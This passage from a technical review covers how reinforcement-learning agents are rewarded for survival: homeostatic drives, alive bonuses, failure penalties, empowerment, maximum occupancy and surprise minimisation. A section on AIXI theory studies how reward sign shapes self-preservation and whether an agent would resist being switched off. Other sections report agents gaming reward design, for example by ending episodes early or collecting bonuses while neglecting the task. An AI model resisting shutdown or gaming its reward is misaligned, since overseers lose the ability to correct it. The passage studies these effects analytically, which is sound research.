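This reward is minus a squared distance from 60. The set point and the shape of the drive both follow from the survival curve, which partly answers the complaint that the exponents in the drive formula are arbitrary. If a flat battery were more dangerous than an overfull one, the curve and the reward would both be lopsided. The curve also puts different dangers on a common scale. Poison adds log 0.5, or −0.69, to the reward, the same as spending one step 26 units from the ideal charge. The chances of surviving independent dangers multiply, so their logarithms add. Hunger therefore doesn't reduce the value of a drink,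 although it does in Keramati and Gutkin's theory.

This reward requires a curve that gives the probability of survival for each internal state. Yoshida assumes that the curve is already available to the agent or its body, and suggests that evolution might provide it. For a physical robot, an engineer could estimate it from how often such robots fail at each temperature or charge. In the grid world, the same formula determined both the reward and when the agent died, so the reward matched the actual risk of death by construction.

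The agent didn't know at first which of the two objects was food and which was poison. It sensed its position, the position of both objects, what it had just eaten and its battery level to the nearest 5 units or so. Each episode began with a charge of 60 and ended in death. An agent that never ate would more likely than not die within about 13 steps, and agents that acted at random had a median life of no more than 25 steps. The learning agent's median life grew over training. It ate more food, and its battery was near 60 on average when it died. It ate a median of zero poison, but this is weak evidence that it had learned to avoid poison. In 25 steps, an agent acting at random would eat poison about 0.6 times on average, so its median would probably be zero too.

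*Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) extended the method to worlds that the agent sees as images. Agents with a single reward derived from survival also learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilise their internal variables in these worlds.

### When dying pays

When an episode ends, a learning program has to give the terminal state a value, usually zero because no rewards follow. Whether zero is good or bad depends on the return the agent would get by living. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −0.1 for each step it lives. At $\gamma = 0.9$, living forever gives a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1 and dying at once gives 0, so the best policy is to die. If the designer adds 0.2 to the reward for every step, living forever gives a return of +1 and the best policy is to live. In a world without terminal states, adding a constant to every reward raises the return of every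 policy equally, so the best policy stays the same.

The same body can therefore produce opposite behaviour under different rewards. These are the returns for an agent with a steady drive of 0.1, when death has a value of zero and $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Reward at each step | Living for ever | Dying on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the current drive | −1 | 0, apart from the cost of the last step |
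| Fall in drive | 0 | −0.9, if drive rises to 1 at death |
| 1 for being alive | 10 | 0 |

An agent penalised for its current drive can stop the penalties by dying, which may be one reason Yoshida et al. got better results with a reward based on the difference in drive.

Rewarding a fall in drive avoids the problem through the last term in Metoyer's identity for episodes that stop. If an episode ends after $T$ steps at drive $D_T$, that term subtracts $\gamma^{T-1} D_T$ from the return. An agent that stayed at the same drive for ever would instead lose a smaller amount at every step from $T$ onwards, and these losses add up to

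$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=T}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D_T = \gamma^{T-1} D_T$$

The amounts are equal, so an agent loses exactly as much reward by dying at drive $D_T$ as by living at that drive forever. An agent that starves loses reward as its drive rises and never regains any of it.

In a simulation by Yoshida (2025), energy has a set point of 0, and the agent dies if its energy falls below −1 or rises above 1. Drive is the squared deviation from the set point, and the reward is scaled by a factor of 100. Death from hunger or overeating therefore always occurs at the highest possible drive, so staying alive can never leave the agent permanently worse off than dying.

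A sudden accident, by contrast, can give the agent a higher return than staying alive. Suppose this world also had a cliff, and the agent's energy normally slipped from 0 to 0.5 and back every two steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its return from living forever, starting at the set point, would be about −13. Jumping off the cliff at the set point would give a return of 0, because the episode would end with no unmet need. A hungry agent would do best to eat first and then jump. A designer can prevent this by making damage one of the internal variables, so that the fall raises the drive, or by recording the maximum drive at every death.

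### Why the log reward is different

Every reward in Yoshida's grid world is zero or negative, and every episode ends in death. The log reward discourages the agent from dying quickly to end the penalties, because it penalizes the risk of dying at the step where the agent takes that risk. A step with a 1% risk of death gives a reward of about -0.01, and certain death would give a reward of negative infinity.

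How strongly this favours a long life depends on what happens to the sum of rewards after death. In the derivation, the sum covers all $T$ steps, as if the body carried on regardless. In the experiment, the episode stops. For an agent that faces the same risk at every step, the returns are:

| Risk of death per step | Average life in steps | Sum stops at death, γ = 1 | Sum stops at death, γ = 0.95 | Sum never stops, γ = 0.95 |
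|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | −1.01 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −1.05 | −0.73 | −2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.39 | −1.32 | −13.9 |

Without discounting, an agent that lives for 100 steps on average scores almost the same as one that lives for 10, because its penalty per step is a tenth as large but lasts ten times as long. For small risks, the total is always about −1, the same as a single penalty of 1 at death. Discounting reduces the penalty for a later death, so the agent again has a clear reason to live longer. Yoshida used $\gamma = 0.95$ and doesn't state what value the learner gave to death. If it was zero, the agent learned to survive largely because of discounting.

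### What a universal learner would do

Martin and colleagues proved general results about the sign of rewards for AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows exactly how its environment works. In their framework the value of certain death is zero, even though no one enters that number anywhere, because an agent that receives no more percepts receives no more rewards. Two theorems follow:

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above zero.
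- If rewards are bounded and always negative, AIμ will take such an action whenever one is available.

Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best when they range from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards determines how strongly the agent is driven to preserve itself, which affects whether it would resist being switched off.

The first theorem covers only certain death. Suppose an agent can live safely and receive a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted return of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. It can also gamble once, with a 50% chance of dying and a 50% chance of receiving 12 and then returning to the safe life. The gamble has an expected return of 0.5 × (12 + 0.9 × 10) = 10.5, so the agent takes it. With non-negative rewards, an agent can lose future reward by dying, but it will still risk death if the reward for surviving the gamble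 is large enough.

AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, and its estimate of its own risk of dying falls towards zero as it survives. For every risky environment, AIXI also considers a safe version that produces the same percepts but never kills it. Surviving a danger is always at least as likely in the safe version, so survival shifts AIXI's belief towards that version, and only AIXI's death could be evidence against it.

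For example, suppose an agent faces a 10% risk of death per step but starts out thinking it equally likely that the risk is 10% or zero. Its initial estimate of the risk is therefore 5%. The longer it survives, the further this estimate falls below the true risk, reaching 2.6% after 10 steps and 0.05% after 50. Only about 1 agent in 200 survives 50 steps, but those that do are almost sure they are safe.

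The agent's estimate of the risk of death falls only for the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that could jump off a cliff but never does. What it observes is equally likely whether or not the cliff is deadly, so it never becomes confident that jumping is harmless. AIXI may therefore conclude that it will live forever without concluding that it would survive every possible action.

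Yoshida's agent doesn't make this mistake about its battery, because its reward tells it the true risk at every step.

### The same mistake in ordinary programs

Some learning programs have an unintended bias toward long or short episodes. *Imitation learning* trains an agent to copy an expert, often with a reward that the program learns. *DERAIL* (2020) reports that many implementations wrongly give terminal states a value of zero. The agent then prolongs episodes if the learned rewards are positive and ends them early if they are negative. *DERAIL* includes two small tasks to detect this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave for a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a biased program does well on one and badly on the other.

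*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows the bias in trained agents. With positive rewards, agents failed in every environment, and every episode ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task with several possible endings, they led to shorter episodes but fewer successes, because agents also ended episodes by failing. "Neutral" rewards did better in that task, with slightly longer episodes because the agents completed it.

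The same problem affects simulated robots. In many standard balancing and walking tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) points out that if rewards can be negative, for example because energy use is penalised, ending the episode as early as possible may be a good strategy. It shows such a false solution in a pendulum-balancing task. The remedies are to penalise termination, to give an *alive bonus* for every step before termination, or to use only positive rewards, which needs no tuning.

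### Paying robots to stay upright

An alive bonus is a constant reward for each step on which the robot has not failed. It gives the robot something to lose by falling, much as the positive rewards do in Martin and colleagues' first theorem. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching simulated characters to copy recorded movements, can discourage falling without a separate bonus. It ends the episode when the character's torso touches the ground, and the character earns nothing after that. This discourages falling only if the character would have earned something by staying up. Ending the episode early also keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the floor.

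The size of the survival bonus affects what an agent learns. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, then tested it without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the walker struggled to find even a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the other rewards.

A much larger bonus can work in a different set-up. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained walking controllers for three humanoid robots, two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas and the Unitree G1, with a survival reward of 30 per step. Following steering commands perfectly earned at most 10 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the survival rewards for staying up indefinitely add up to 3,000. The bonus's stated purpose is to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive despite penalties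 for jerky movement, high torque and sliding feet.

The robots nevertheless learned to follow commands and walked with human-like gaits on real hardware. A constant bonus doesn't change the ranking of policies that never fall, so it shouldn't distort the best policy much. But the agent may settle for standing still before it discovers walking. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by first training the controller to imitate human motion, starting each episode from a pose in the recordings. In the *Learning to Locomote* experiment, the walker had to find a gait by itself.

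"Survival" in these systems means that the simulator hasn't stopped the episode. For the Atlas robots, an episode stops if the feet collide or a contact force exceeds 12,000 newtons. It also stops if the torso drops below half a metre while the robot is following random commands. The designers chose these limits, and the controller is trained to conserve its battery or limit wear on its joints only as far as the reward includes them.

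### How large a penalty is enough

The other remedy is to penalize the agent by an amount $p$ for failing. In the example where each step gives a reward of −0.1, a large enough penalty makes living the better choice. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, a finite penalty is always enough. For any penalty above a threshold $p^*$, every optimal policy stays in the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, and does the original task as well as any safe policy can.

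With discrete time steps, a sufficient penalty is anything above

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

$T_f$ is the longest time the agent can last once failure has become unavoidable, and $R_U$ is the highest reward it can collect in that time. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action that leads outside the kernel, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that leads into it, and $V_{\min}$ is the best safe policy's lowest return from any viable state. If every step gives a reward of $-0.1$, including the one on which the agent fails, and failure is immediate, then $V_{\min} = -1$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and the threshold is 0.9.

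The threshold grows quickly when death is slow. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot drives along a shelf. It loses reward at a rate of 1 while on the shelf, except at the far end, and gains reward at a rate of 1 while falling off the edge. It breaks when it hits the ground. With a shelf 1 unit long, a speed of 0.2 and a discount that shrinks a reward's weight by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, their formula gives these thresholds:

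| Duration of the fall | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 39 |
| 5 | 295 |

An agent that heavily discounts future rewards gives little weight to a penalty that arrives long after its fatal mistake. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a mortal robot could be penalised as soon as its charge is too low to reach the charger, rather than when it stops, which may be an hour later.

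Badly chosen task rewards also raise the threshold. In a simulation of a satellite that must not crash or drift out of range, the designers gave a reward of 1 for being near the right height. The satellite received this reward even when it was moving too fast to be saved, and a safe policy needed a penalty of 111. Penalizing high speed and thruster use instead raised the threshold to 136, because it also penalized some safe states. With no task reward, any penalty above zero was enough.

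The theorem requires that rewards are bounded, that the time to failure has an upper limit, and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to a world with chance events if there are still states in which the agent can guarantee its safety. Physical bodies have no such states, and without them the researchers expect penalising failure to make the agent worse at its task.

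A penalty also can't reliably hold an agent to a small but acceptable risk. In another of their examples, the best policy within the permitted risk takes a fatal but rewarding action 10% of the time. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so it might take the action any fraction of the time. The guarantee also fails for neural networks, where changing the estimated value of a fatal state can change the values of safe ones. Whether a finite penalty is enough for them is an open question.

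### Survival as a discount

Discounting can represent the chance of death. An agent that has a 10% risk of dying at each step and gets no reward after death weights a reward ten steps away by $0.9^{10}$, as an immortal agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ does. If the risk depends on the agent's state and action, the discount should too.

Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, used this idea to study the treatment of patients in intensive care. The reward is 1 when a patient leaves the unit alive and 0 at all other times. The discount at each step is $1 - h(s,a)$, where $h$ is the risk of death in state $s$ under treatment $a$. The value of a treatment is then

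$$Q(s,a) = \bigl(1 - h(s,a)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

which is the probability that the patient survives the stay if treatment is optimal from then on. Unlike Yoshida's log reward, this is the survival probability itself and not a lower bound on it. It would correctly prefer the policy that survives 55% of the time to the one that survives 50%. But it relies on the stay coming to an end. A robot that must survive indefinitely has no discharge date, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero.

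Nanayakkara estimated the risks from the records of 18,472 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,828 died. The resulting values clearly separated patients who lived from those who died. A standard method, with a reward of +1 for release and −1 for death, gave high values even to many patients in their last 24 hours. Nanayakkara doesn't claim that the learned treatments were better than the doctors' decisions.

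In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) propose a method for agents with no natural end point. They multiply both the reward $r$ and the discount $\gamma$ by a survival probability $\alpha(s,a)$, which falls when the agent breaks a limit such as a maximum joint torque. Breaking a limit therefore reduces the current reward and the weight on all later rewards.

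This deters the agent only if it has reward to lose, so rewards can't be negative. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that earns 1 per step and breaks no limits has a return of 10, while one with $\alpha = 0.95$ at every step has a return of 6.6. If the reward is −0.1 per step instead, the returns are −1 and −0.66, so the agent gets a higher return by breaking the limits.

Their mathematics also explains what an alive bonus does. Suppose the process stops at a random time, with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. Adding a constant $\eta$ to every reward then raises the return, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, by $\eta$ times the probability that the agent is still alive at that time. The bonus is therefore the weight that the designer gives survival relative to the task. A reward written as "1 minus effort" already contains such a bonus, because the agent receives the 1 at every step it is alive.

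Milosevic and colleagues used a reward of this kind to train a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, and counted excessive speed, ground impact, joint torque and muscle use as violations. The humanoid's best gait was as realistic as that of the leading specialised method, and took 21 million simulation steps to learn instead of 90 million. When the humanoid broke a limit, it kept moving and only lost credit for later rewards, rather than dying. The method doesn't guarantee that any single action is safe. It is also poorly suited to dangers with a fixed cumulative limit, such as total radiation exposure, because the agent doesn't keep track of how much of the limit it has used.

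## The drive to keep acting and keep options open

A designer who writes a survival curve or a penalty for falling has to know in advance what can kill the agent. But an agent that must last for years in a changing world will also meet dangers that nobody foresaw. Such an agent needs many possible responses because, by Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator can keep a variable steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Christov-Moore and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent protects its body best over a long period by having as much control as possible over everything that affects its survival. They measure this control by empowerment, the quantity that Guckelsberger and Salge wanted agents to maximise, and hold that more empowerment means, on average, more integrity.

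Their argument starts from the fact that a dead agent has no empowerment, but this doesn't imply that a living agent with more empowerment is safer than one with less.

### Counting reachable futures

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, and Polani later co-wrote the argument from embodiment. For an agent in state $s$ that looks $n$ steps ahead, it is

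$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

Here $I$ is the *mutual information* between the sequence of actions and the final state $S_n$, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about where the agent ends up. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a telephone line, with the actions as the message sent and the final state as the message received. If an agent can perfectly control which of $N$ distinguishable outcomes occurs, its empowerment is $\log_2 N$ bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains.

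In one example, an agent on a large grid can stay put or move to any of the four neighbouring squares, and every move succeeds. One square may contain a fatal pit.

| Position | Outcomes in one step | Outcomes in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 (2.32 bits) | 13 (3.70 bits) |
| Beside the pit | 5 (2.32 bits) | 12 (3.58 bits) |
| In the pit | 1 (0 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |

If the agent compares the empowerment of the squares it could move to, it won't step into the pit, where its empowerment would be zero. But standing beside the pit barely lowers its empowerment. Falling in counts as one of its five possible outcomes, and over two steps the only square it can no longer reach is the one on the far side of the pit. Looking four steps ahead doesn't help, because the loss is only 0.07 bits. An agent at the edge is in danger if a gust of wind might push it in, but its empowerment reflects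 that danger only if the calculation includes the gusts.

With a short horizon, empowerment can also stay high when death is unavoidable but a few steps away. Suppose the agent has enough charge for three steps and no charger within reach. Its one-step empowerment is still 2.32 bits, but its four-step empowerment is zero because every sequence of four actions ends in death.

This last figure assumes that "dead" is a single outcome. If the place where the agent dies also counts, it can still choose among 25 places to die, which gives 4.64 bits. Empowerment needs no list of dangers, but the designer still has to decide which differences between outcomes count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by adding a "sensor" to the formula, which selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control.

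Random outcomes don't count as options. If a floor is so slippery that every action sends the agent to a random neighbouring square, the agent may end up in many places, but its empowerment is zero because its actions don't affect where it lands.

The empowerment formula scores states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that the distribution of actions that achieves the maximum in this formula differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent follows. Such an agent typically calculates the empowerment of each state within reach and moves to the one with the highest value. The original definition fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets each action depend on what has happened so far, which suits an agent that can observe its situation as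 it acts.

### Maximising the variety of future paths

An agent could have many options and never use them. Ramírez-Ruiz's group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona proposed a drive to use them. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022), the goal of behaviour is to take as many different paths through the world as possible, and food and survival matter only because they let the agent keep moving. They call this the *maximum occupancy principle*, and the quantity the agent maximises is path entropy:

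$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\bigr)\right]$$

The entropy $H(A \mid s_t)$ measures how varied the agent's actions are in state $s_t$. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing, and $\ln N$ if it chooses evenly among $N$ actions. The second entropy measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of the first and second entropy, respectively. Most experiments used $\beta = 0$, so only variety of action counted.

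A dead agent has only one "action", staying dead, so death has a value of zero. The formula has no term for survival, but with a finite set of actions the entropy is never negative, and an agent that dies loses all the variety of action it could still have had. The entropy therefore works much like an alive bonus whose size depends on how freely the agent can act.

To see how strongly this protects the agent, suppose that it always has five actions, of which four are safe and one is fatal. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V'}$, where $V'$ is the value of the state it leads to. The value of being alive satisfies

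$$V = \ln\left(1 + 4e^{\gamma V}\right)$$

and the fatal action has a probability of $e^{-V}$:

| Discount factor | Chance of the fatal action at each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 18 |
| 0.9 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

A far-sighted agent almost always avoids death, but it keeps a small chance of choosing the fatal action because that action also adds a little variety. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each step alive would never choose it.

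Continuous actions bring back the problem of negative rewards. If an agent chooses a force uniformly at random from a range of width $w$, the entropy is $\ln w$, which is negative when $w$ is less than 1. A range of 2 newtons gives an entropy of 0.69 per step, but the same range expressed as 0.002 kilonewtons gives −6.2. If death had a value of zero, the agent using kilonewtons would do best to die. Designers therefore have to check the units before relying on path entropy to keep a robot alive.

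Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle on an agent in a four-room building with a food source in a corner of each room. The agent could store up to 100 units of energy and used 1 per step, and in the main test each visit to a food source supplied 10. Over 50,000 steps it visited all four rooms. It wandered when its energy was high but went straight to food, with hardly any variation, when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time beside one source, and one that moved at random starved before exploring much of the building.

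The researchers gave the food-seeking agent random actions at a rate that made it live about as long as the occupancy agent. The comparison therefore shows that the occupancy agent behaved more variedly over a similar lifespan, but it can't show that a drive for variety makes an agent live longer.

In another test, a "mouse" had to get past a pursuing "cat" to reach its food. The occupancy agent lured the cat around an obstacle and then ate, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. An agent rewarded for being alive used the same trick but went clockwise 90% of the time. When its energy was low, the occupancy agent risked capture to avoid starving.

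The difference was clearest when the agents balanced a pole on a moving cart, where an agent "died" if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the end of the track. The agent rewarded for staying alive held the pole nearly upright, as far as possible from failure. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side across the permitted range, which the researchers call dancing. This brings the pole closer to the limit than survival requires.

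Giving weight to the unpredictability of the next state adds another risk. When the researchers made the motor fail at random on one half of the track, agents with $\beta$ above zero spent more time on that half, which could shorten their lives considerably. In the building with four rooms, agents with a larger $\beta$ were also drawn to a room where moves had random results, but those that looked further ahead spent less time there because they couldn't count on reaching food.

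The principle also worked for a simulated four-legged robot with too many possible states for an exact solution. With no task reward, the robot learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump or spin. When the researchers added an energy store and a food source, it went directly to the food and then roamed.

### Minimising surprise

Another family of drives points the opposite way and rewards the agent for ending up in states it expects. In information theory, the surprise of a state is $-\ln p(s)$, so a state with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11 and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, define the utility of a state as $\ln p(s \mid m)$, where $m$ is the agent's model of the states it should occupy. The drive is then

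$$D(s) = -\ln p(s \mid m)$$

If the model is a bell curve around a set point $h^*$ with spread $\sigma$, this becomes

$$D(h) = \frac{(h - h^*)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

which is the squared distance from a set point again. The spread also settles how much each need counts. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies both the deviation and the spread by 1.8, so differences in drive stay the same, unlike in Keramati and Gutkin's formula.

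Yoshida's reward is also the log of a probability, but it uses the probability of surviving in a state rather than the probability of being in it, which is used here. The two can differ. For example, a miner who works every day in a dangerous tunnel isn't surprised to be there, even though he could die there.

This drive comes from neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, which holds that living things persist by keeping their long-run surprise low. An organism usually can't calculate its surprise, so in the theory it minimises *free energy*, which is never smaller than the surprise. It can reduce free energy by revising its beliefs to fit its sensations, or by acting so that its sensations fit its beliefs. The theory of action based on the second route is called *active inference*.

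An agent can also learn what to expect. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, used the reward

$$r_t = \ln p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where the program estimates the distribution $p_\theta$ from the states the agent has visited so far in the current episode. The agent gets more reward for familiar states, and it receives the current estimate as an input, so it can plan to make future states familiar.

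This reward produces useful behaviour when the world is disruptive. In the video game *Tetris*, blocks keep falling and fill the board unless the player clears rows. An agent rewarded only for minimising surprise learned to play almost perfectly, whereas agents rewarded for novelty piled up ever more varied patterns of blocks and got worse. In *Doom*, a shooting game, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal as objects flew at it, while novelty-seeking versions jumped off.

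The same reward achieves little in a calm world, because an agent can make its surroundings predictable by doing nothing. Berseth and colleagues measured how much an agent could reduce the variety of states compared with random play, and expected their method to do badly on most Atari games.

The agent would also accept more surprise now to have less later. In a haunted house with enemies chasing it, the agent could reach a safe room through doors that moved each episode. The best policy was to search for the doors, but the agent learned it only when the researchers added a bonus for exploring. The bonus also improved the agent's gait on a treadmill. Rewards for novelty and predictability can work together because the exploration bonus measured novelty against everything the agent had ever experienced, while the surprise reward covered only the current episode.

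An embodied agent that learns its expected state from experience can come to maintain a harmful state. If a robot has spent nine steps in ten with a nearly flat battery, the reward for a flat battery is $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$ and the reward for a full one is $\ln 0.1 = -2.3$, so the robot has a reason to keep its battery low. An agent can come to maintain an injury in the same way. A fixed set point would prevent this.

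### The dark room

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. The paper is a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

The theorist, Chris Thornton, poses a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, an agent should shut out all sensation. If it depends on the agent's interpretation of the world, any behaviour can minimise surprise under some interpretation, so the theory is true by definition.

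Friston, the physicist, replies that the theory concerns surprise relative to a model, $H(s \mid m)$, not the variability of sensations themselves, $H(s)$. Suppose an agent's model gives a 90% probability to light and 10% to darkness. In surroundings that match the model, its average surprise is 0.33. A dark room never changes, but every observation there has a surprise of 2.3, so the agent should leave. A cave animal has a different model and should stay. Friston accepts that the theory is a tautology like "the fit survive", and regards it as a description of things that exist rather than instructions for how to live.

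Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). Hunger might seem to give the agent a reason to leave, but it doesn't answer the objection because hunger in a dark room is perfectly predictable. As the philosopher Colin Klein had noted, it gets steadily worse and then one dies. Friston's reply gives the agent a reason to leave if the agent predicts that it won't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Such an explanation is either false or fits any behaviour.

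Two replies followed in the same year. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that organisms have built-in optimistic predictions, such as that their blood sugar will be adequate even during a famine. The body holds these predictions firmly, so the organism has to act to make them true. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent minimising surprise over a long future must first learn about the world, so it will leave the room out of curiosity and accept more surprise for a while.

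Sun and Firestone answered both replies in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. Against the first, they imagine a "Homeostatic Room", which also has a nutrient drip and a thermostat, so that every bodily prediction comes true. People would still want to leave. Adding predictions about friends and hikes would explain why, but only by relabeling people's desires as predictions. Pessimistic predictions are a further problem. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to prevent it, though the theory seems to imply that the prediction should cause the drinking.

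They object to the second reply because "long-term" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They also mention a terminally ill patient who takes the trip of a lifetime with little time left to benefit from better predictions.

*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* defends Friston's original answer but rejects the appeal to optimism, because an agent whose model favoured dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" in seeking them out. Klein agrees with Sun and Firestone about motivation, and adds that a theory can fit all the behaviour and still be wrong about how brains produce it.

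The dispute matters most for a theory that aims to explain the whole mind with one principle. A robot's designer can write down the states the robot should expect, and minimising surprise then works as a homeostatic drive. But the motivation comes from these expectations, and minimising surprise doesn't explain why an embodied agent should expect to be alive, so the expectations need another source, just as a set point does.

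The Homeostatic Room also distinguishes the drives. An agent with a set point for each bodily need would stay. An empowerment agent would leave if it could control more outside, and so would an occupancy agent if the world outside offered more actions and wasn't too dangerous.

### Can an agent seek both variety and stability?

The family that raises entropy and the family that lowers surprise conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can keep a few internal variables steady in order to vary everything else. A mammal that holds its temperature steady can live in a desert or on a glacier, while a lizard has to stay where the sun suits it. Bernard similarly held that a stable internal environment is the precondition of a free life.

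Surprise minimisation also contains a preference for variety of its own. Schwartenbeck and colleagues score a policy by how closely the outcomes it makes likely match the outcomes the agent expects to reach. This score splits into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(s_T \mid \pi) \,\|\, P(s_T \mid m)\bigr) = H\bigl(P(s_T \mid \pi)\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\ln P(s_T \mid m)\bigr]$$

The first part is the entropy of the outcomes, and the second is expected utility. If an agent expects to visit two feeding places equally often, visiting both at random scores 0 and always visiting the same one scores −0.69. Because the score rewards matching expected frequencies, an agent whose model gives death a probability of 1% gets its best score by dying 1% of the time. The penalty for never dying is only 0.01, but a designer who wants the agent to survive has to make the modelled probability of death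 very small.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, proposes that all these drives have the same form. Each raises some entropy subject to a constraint:

| Drive | What should vary | What holds it in check |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Outcomes | The agent's actions must determine them |
| Active inference | Future states and, in its fuller versions, policies | States must fit the agent's model of itself |
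| Maximum occupancy | Actions and, if $\beta > 0$, states | Nothing explicit; dead agents have no options |

Empowerment is based on the mutual information between an agent's actions $A$ and its later observations $O$, which can be written as $I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$. The first term rewards varied observations, and the second subtracts the variety that the agent doesn't control. Kiefer points out that active inference without preferences reduces to seeking information, which makes it close to empowerment. An occupancy agent with a negative $\beta$ is also close to empowerment, since it varies its actions but prefers predictable results.

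Kiefer's main objection is to how Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death, as a state in which nothing more happens. In the physical world, a dead body decays and its matter scatters into a vast number of possible arrangements, so death increases entropy. Kiefer concludes that death "ought to be *attractive*" to an agent that simply maximises entropy, unless the agent already distinguishes itself from its surroundings. Dividing the world into "actions" and "states" implicitly makes that distinction.

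The objection is weaker when $\beta = 0$, because a corpse performs no actions however fast it decays. When $\beta$ is positive, the objection can be decisive. Suppose a living agent chooses freely among five actions with predictable results, which gives $\ln 5 = 1.6$ per step, while its remains would drift at random among 100 states, which gives $\beta \ln 100 = 4.6\beta$ per step. Death then has the higher value whenever $\beta$ is above 0.35. The survival instinct in the maximum occupancy principle therefore depends on a modelling choice about what counts as the agent, much as the behaviour of an agent with negative rewards depends on the value its designer gives to death.

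Drives with a common form can still produce different behaviour. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared them on a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source emptied or refilled at random, and the agent had to stand on a source to tell whether it held food. A meal supplied 15 units of energy, each step used 1, and the agent could store up to 30. The active inference agent had no preferences except that it considered running out of energy unlikely.

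The occupancy agent travelled between both sources and became much more single-minded when its energy fell to about 15. The active inference agent settled beside one source, where it had food and could see whether more was coming. How firmly it settled there depended on a precision setting, $d$, which the researchers chose. As they raised $d$ from 0.5 to 10, the agent lived longer, but the entropy of its positions fell from 2.7 to 0.7. This is like going from being spread evenly over about 15 squares to being spread evenly over 2 squares.

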